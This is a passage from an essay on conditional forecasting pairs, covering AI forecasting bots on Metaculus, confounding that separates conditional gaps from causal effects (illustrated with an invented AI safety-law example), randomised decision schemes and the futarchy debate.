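AI forecasters could fill some of these gaps, since they can answer questions that are neither fun nor likely to earn points. In Metaculus' spring 2026 tournament, 173 bots forecast on 297 questions, and ten professional forecasters answered 99 of them as a human benchmark. The professionals still beat the best bots, but the gap had nearly closed. Metaculus' *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) combined several analyses and found that bots were better than the general public and close to the community prediction.

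AI forecasters are also cheap. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, from July 2026, Alexander tried a system from the company FutureSearch that produced a forecast in five minutes for $8. At that price, forecasting both branches of all 60 pairs planned for the Conditional Cup would cost $960, and monthly updates would cost about $11,500 a year. A program could also forecast the parent, the child and both branches together, and use the identity to catch inconsistencies like those on Manifold. Metaculus already has much of what it would need, since its *FutureEval* (2026) runs major AI models on most of the site's open questions.

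It is less clear how good the answers would be. The spring tournament covered events from January to May 2026, such as Tesla's quarterly deliveries, and doing well in it is only weak evidence of skill at forecasting a treaty or a catastrophe decades away. Alexander had the same doubt when he asked two AI forecasters about a US-China treaty to slow down AI, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centres. They gave it 1% and 2.2%, and he was reluctant to accept either figure. Their agreement is not very reassuring. AI forecasters may rely on similar models and the same websites, so 15 bots could provide far fewer than 15 independent opinions.

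Even if bots answered every neglected pair, the default community prediction would exclude their forecasts, so most readers would still see the median forecast of about a dozen people.

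## When does the gap measure the effect of an event or a policy?

Metaculus wanted conditional pairs to show the impact of policies, but also welcomed pairs of events with a common cause. These aims conflict, because a common cause can produce a large gap even when neither event affects the other. Some pairs combine an effect with a common cause. In one that Metaculus suggested, the parent was Ukraine severing the land bridge between Russia and Crimea, and the child was whether Russia would control any formerly Ukrainian territory. Cutting the land bridge would make Russian positions harder to supply, but it would also show that Ukraine's army was stronger than many people had thought. Forecasters should count both in the if-yes branch, though only the supply problem is an effect of cutting the land bridge.

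A falling barometer is a sign of rain, but pushing its needle down doesn't make it rain. Researchers who study causation write P(B|do(A)) for the probability of B if someone brings A about, rather than just learning that A happened. The effect of A on B is P(B|do(A)) − P(B|do(not A)). The gap equals this effect if, apart from A's own consequences, people learn nothing relevant to B by finding out whether A happened.

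### Where a gap can come from

In 2022, traders on a play-money market put the chance that someone would launch a nuclear weapon in combat that year at 18% if NATO declared a no-fly zone in Ukraine. In *Prediction market does not imply causation*, the blogger Dynomight (2022) used the separate prices for a launch and a declaration to calculate that the chance was 5.4% if NATO did not declare one. By these estimates, a launch was 3.3 times as likely with a declaration as without one.

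The obvious explanation is that A affects B, because NATO and Russian planes could clash and the conflict could escalate. Dynomight thought this was probably right, but the numbers could be the same even if the no-fly zone had no effect. Outsiders don't know how aggressive NATO's leaders are. Declaring a no-fly zone would show that they were willing to take risks, and such leaders might also send tanks, which could itself lead to a launch.

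Signs that B is coming can also affect A. If Russia visibly prepared to use a nuclear weapon, NATO might declare a no-fly zone in response. Dynomight gives the example of a climate treaty that has no effect on emissions. Voters demand it only after emissions have risen and the weather has become frightening, so the treaty tends to accompany high emissions. Finally, a confounder could drive both events. A sudden collapse of the front, for instance, might make both a NATO intervention and a nuclear launch more likely.

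Strictly speaking, the leaders' aggressiveness is also a confounder, since it influences both events, but it deserves separate mention because nobody can look it up. Confounding can also occur without secret information. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* (Anders_H, 2015) gives an example in which everyone knows that the winner of a US election does not affect whether North Korea attacks. The confounder is whether Kim Jong-Un stays in power. There are seven equally likely scenarios, and in two of them the US suffers a nuclear attack, whoever is president. Hillary Clinton wins in three scenarios and Jeb Bush in four, with one attack in each group. The conditional probability of an attack is therefore 1/3 if Clinton wins and 1/4 if Bush wins, although P(B|do(A)) is 2/7 for both candidates.

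### A safety law that looks harmful

Confounding can even reverse the sign of the gap. Suppose that AI is either in a dangerous state or in a safer one, and nobody yet knows which. A legislature is more likely to pass a safety law if AI is dangerous, and the law cuts the risk of catastrophe by a quarter in either state. (All the numbers are invented.)

| | Dangerous state | Safer state |
|---|---|---|
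| Chance of this state | 30% | 70% |
| Chance that the law passes | 50% | 10% |
| Chance of catastrophe without the law | 20% | 2% |
| Chance of catastrophe with the law | 15% | 1.5% |

The law passes with a probability of 0.30 × 50% + 0.70 × 10% = 22%. The dangerous state accounts for 15 of those 22 points, so anyone who learns that the law has passed should raise their probability of danger from 30% to 15/22, or 68.2%. If the law fails, they should lower it to 15/78, or 19.2%. Perfect forecasters would then give these answers to the conditional pair:

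If-yes branch: 68.2% × 15% + 31.8% × 1.5% = 10.7%

If-no branch: 19.2% × 20% + 80.8% × 2% = 5.5%

To find the effect of the law, one has to leave the chance of danger at 30%, because passing a law does not make AI more dangerous:

P(catastrophe | do(law)) = 30% × 15% + 70% × 1.5% = 5.6%

P(catastrophe | do(no law)) = 30% × 20% + 70% × 2% = 7.4%

The gap is +5.2 points, but the law's effect is a reduction of nearly two points. A legislator who mistook the gap for the effect would vote against a law that works.

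In the cases where the law passes, the risk without it would have been 14.3%. The law lowers that by 3.6 points, but these cases were already 8.8 points riskier than the others. The law would have to cut the risk by more than 62% for the if-yes branch to fall below the if-no branch. Better forecasting wouldn't help, because these forecasters already know every number in the table.

### Timing and splitting

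A simple precaution is to choose a parent that resolves well before the child. Dynomight discusses markets on a company's share price if it fires its chief executive. A falling price may cause the firing, so it is better to ask about the price in two years if the firing happens within a month, because the later price cannot cause the earlier firing. But the firing could still be a bad sign, even if the chief executive was terrible, because a new owner might hate the chief executive and intend to wreck the company out of spite. Similarly, the safety law could pass years before any catastrophe, and the gap would still have the wrong sign.

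One can also split the pair by the suspected confounder. In the example, forecasters would give 15% and 20% for the dangerous state and 1.5% and 2% for the safer one, so the law would look helpful in both. Weighting these answers by the overall chance of each state, 30% and 70%, gives the correct 5.6% and 7.4%. In general, for a confounder C:

P(B|do(A)) = P(C) × P(B|A and C) + P(not C) × P(B|A and not C)

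This works only if C accounts for all the confounding and Metaculus can resolve a question about it. "AI is in a dangerous state" is too vague to resolve, so someone would have to choose an indicator, such as a survey of experts. If the survey identified the state correctly 80% of the time, splitting by its result would give 9.0% with the law and 6.0% without. The gap would shrink from about five points to three but still have the wrong sign.

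Anders_H also notes that the number of markets grows exponentially with the number of confounders. Five yes-or-no confounders create 32 combinations, each needing its own pair, and a dozen forecasters won't answer 32 pairs carefully. People may also disagree about what the confounders are, or change their minds while the questions are open. Dynomight is wary of the approach because it requires controlling for everything that influences both A and B, but for nothing that A changes. If the safety law works by reducing the number of dangerous models, splitting the question by that number would hide the law's benefit.

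### Letting chance decide

If chance determines whether A happens, A is no longer a sign of anything else. A nearly tied election comes close to this, because the winner is almost random. The economist Robin Hanson has suggested markets on the consequences of an election that count only if the vote is that close. Dynomight likes the idea but points out that a narrow result can have effects of its own. If one candidate tends to dispute elections, a narrow win by the other could lead to riots. A safety law that passed by one vote might likewise be weaker than most, or easier to repeal.

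A decision-maker can also add the randomness deliberately. Dynomight proposes rolling a 20-sided die. On 1 to 19, the bets are cancelled and the decision-maker chooses freely, with the option of using the market prices as advice. On 20, the bets count and the decision-maker flips a coin to decide. *Replication Markets* (2020) describes a similar scheme for forecasting whether published studies would hold up if someone repeated them. Each study might have a 5% chance of being repeated, and bets on the chosen studies would pay 20 times as much, to give traders a reason to think about every study.

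Choosing studies at random is harmless, but governments are unlikely to decide on a no-fly zone or a safety law at random. Every option needs some chance of being chosen. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) notes that the decision-maker must therefore sometimes take an action that is worse according to the forecasts.

The pair must also cover only the randomised cases. Suppose a coin flip decided the fate of the safety law 5% of the time. If the pair covered all cases, the branches would be 10.2% and 5.5%, almost the same as before. If it covered only the cases decided by the coin, they would be 5.6% and 7.4%.

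Hanson, in *Decision Selection Bias*, prefers a version that randomly rejects about 5% of the changes that would otherwise go ahead, so it never forces anyone to adopt a bad policy. In the example, forecasters would give a 14.3% chance of catastrophe if the legislature approved the law and the lottery then blocked it, against 10.7% if the law went through. The comparison correctly shows that the law cuts the risk by a quarter in the cases where legislators want it. But there would be only a 1.1% chance that the legislature approved the law and the lottery blocked it, so few people would put much work into the forecast for that case.

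### Asking for the effect itself

If Metaculus asked forecasters directly how much the law would change the risk, those in the example would answer "nearly two points lower." Metaculus could not score this answer, or the gap, against any outcome. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, notes that decision markets have the same problem.

Some researchers have designed "self-resolving" markets, which pay people according to other participants' reports instead of an outcome. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) considers them for questions whose answers nobody can verify, but concludes that they reward honesty only if participants have a common prior, meaning that they would all give the same probabilities if they had the same information. That assumption looks doubtful here, because people often seem to disagree about AI risk even after reading the same evidence.

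Another option is to put the causal claim in the child question. Abaluck (2026), in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, gives the example of a biological disaster that counts only if access to a particular AI model was a substantial contributing factor. Forecasts on such a question can be scored, but whoever resolves it has to judge what caused the disaster. Investigators might be able to do that for a disaster that happened, but they would find it much harder to establish that a law had prevented one.

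It therefore seems best to ask for unscored estimates of the effect alongside the pair, and to give more weight to those from people who do well on scored questions about similar subjects, though a good record is only indirect evidence of skill at judging effects.

### The dispute over futarchy

The difference between P(B|A) and P(B|do(A)) matters most to supporters of futarchy, a form of government in which conditional markets determine policy. Citizens would vote on a measure of national welfare, traders would bet on how the country would score on it under each policy, and the government would adopt the policy with the best forecast. Hanson described the underlying idea in 1999.

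In 2025 Dynomight argued that futarchy is fundamentally flawed because it bases decisions on conditional probabilities, and that letting the market make the decision doesn't fix this. In one thought experiment, coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of being a trick coin that always lands heads, and otherwise it always lands tails. A day before trading ends, everyone learns which kind B is. When trading ends, the coin with the higher price gets flipped. Each of its contracts pays $1 if it lands heads, and traders in the other coin get their money back.

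Coin A is the better choice for someone choosing before the reveal. But a contract on coin B is almost free of risk. If B always lands heads, its price will rise, it will be flipped and the contract will pay $1. If it always lands tails, its price will collapse and the buyer will get a refund. Traders should therefore pay far more than 59 cents for the contract. *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* reports that when a Manifold user set up this market, the price of B rose to 90%. The traders were right to pay that much, because B was almost certain to land heads if the market chose it, but that is not the probability needed to compare the coins in advance.

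One reply, *No, futarchy doesn't have this EDT flaw*, recommends cancelling the market 99.9% of the time and otherwise choosing an action at random. (EDT is evidential decision theory, which judges an action by the outcomes one would expect on learning that one had taken it.) Bets count only when the choice is random, so prices should reflect the effects of each action, and the decision-maker can use them freely when the market is cancelled. Dynomight pointed out in the comments that this is the 20-sided die method with a smaller chance of a random choice, so both sides agree that it works in principle.

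They disagree more about whether it is practical. A trader won't spend an hour on a market with a $10,000 subsidy that has a 0.1% chance of paying out. The reply suggests offering $10 million, which still costs $10,000 on average, and having an insurer cover the rare payout for slightly more than that. Commenters doubted that traders would tie up money in markets that almost always cancel. One also noted that the scheme works only for decision-makers who agree to it. For example, someone who wants to know what would happen if Apple sued them can't make Apple decide at random whether to sue.

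Another argument in the reply is that real markets already contain some of this randomness, because institutions sometimes act unpredictably. That is true, but a little randomness isn't enough. In the safety-law example, making 5% of decisions random barely changed the branches.

Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, accepts that the coin prices are badly biased, including in a second version of the experiment where trading ends at a random time. He had already listed "decision selection bias" among the problems of such markets in his 2002 slides, *Conditional Markets*. He thinks it arises when new information appears after traders set prices and someone then uses that information to decide. He advises letting people with inside information trade, and announcing the decision shortly before making it. If the timing is open, each possible moment can have its own market, with waiting as one of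 the options.

*Decision Selection Bias* states more generally that conditional and causal estimates differ only when the decision rests on information that the prices don't include. In the safety law example, if everyone learned the day before the vote that AI was in the dangerous state, the branches would move to 15% and 20%, and the gap would have the right sign.

Hanson and Dynomight both accept that the bias exists and that randomisation removes it. The open question is how often real decisions depend on facts that traders lack. Hanson considers serious bias rare, based on diagrams in which he varied how the outcomes of keeping and firing a chief executive were related. The diagrams show that many relationships cause little bias, but not which ones are common in politics. The Manifold newsletter argues that careful design can avoid the problem, much as a republic can limit gerrymandering.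 It also reports a rock-paper-scissors match in which a futarchy of Manifold users beat a single opponent 4–3, though random play would have won about half the time.

### What carries over to Metaculus

Metaculus forecasts seldom determine how the parent question resolves. No legislature has promised to follow the community prediction, and a high forecast in one branch doesn't make that branch less likely to be annulled. The distortion that arises when people choose an action based on market prices is therefore mostly absent. Forecasters also don't have to tie up money in questions that may be annulled.

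Confounding fully applies to conditional pairs, and Hanson's remedies are harder to use with them. The lawmakers who decide a parent question are unlikely to share what they know by forecasting on Metaculus. The deadline is often years away, which leaves plenty of time for new information to influence the decision. If a vote is scheduled, the forecasts made just before it are probably the best guide to the law's effect. But many parent questions aren't about decisions, so they have no forecasts made just before one.

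Officials might someday pay more attention to the forecasts, and pairs would then have an advantage over ordinary questions. In *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) describe a forecast of many Covid infections that turns out wrong because it leads the government to impose social distancing, which prevents them. Forecasts of infections with and without distancing can both be correct, provided that publishing them affects infections only through the government's choice. But the gap between them still doesn't show the effect of distancing if something else affects both the choice and the infections.

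The pairs about AI need the same caution. Forecasters gave a later date for AGI if three labs hold back, perhaps partly because labs would find it easier to agree to this if progress were already slow. Workshop participants gave compute restrictions a higher chance after a moderate catastrophe. That gap is easier to read as an effect, since they explained how a disaster might change politicians' minds. But rapid progress in AI could cause both disasters and restrictions.

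### Uses for a gap that isn't an effect

A correlational gap is what someone needs if they can't influence A but will have to respond to it. In the safety-law example, the overall chance of catastrophe is 6.6%. An emergency planner who hears that the law has passed should raise this to 10.7%, even though the law itself reduced the risk. The experts who thought extinction more likely if developers had to shut down a power-seeking AI were presumably treating the shutdown as evidence of danger, which is no reason to leave such an AI running.

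Abaluck proposes using conditional forecasts to trigger regulation. AI models with access to the labs' code and research notes would forecast the chance of disaster if development continued as planned, and a high enough figure would lead to a pause. He grants that forecasts of what each possible regulation would do are more relevant to decisions. But those forecasts depend heavily on the details of the regulation, while a high conditional risk is a reason to act even if it doesn't show which action to take.

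Gaps can also help people find out where they disagree. Two forecasters might agree that the safety law cuts the risk by a quarter, while one thinks legislatures act mainly when AI is dangerous and the other thinks they act at random. The first would put the risk at 10.7% if the law passes and 5.5% if it doesn't, and the second would put it at 5.6% and 7.4%. They disagree about when legislatures act, though they seem to disagree about whether the law is dangerous. They could investigate this by checking when legislatures have acted in the past. Two people can also report the same gap when one thinks the law works and the other thinks it does nothing. Asking each forecaster what they would expect if the law passed by chance would distinguish these cases.
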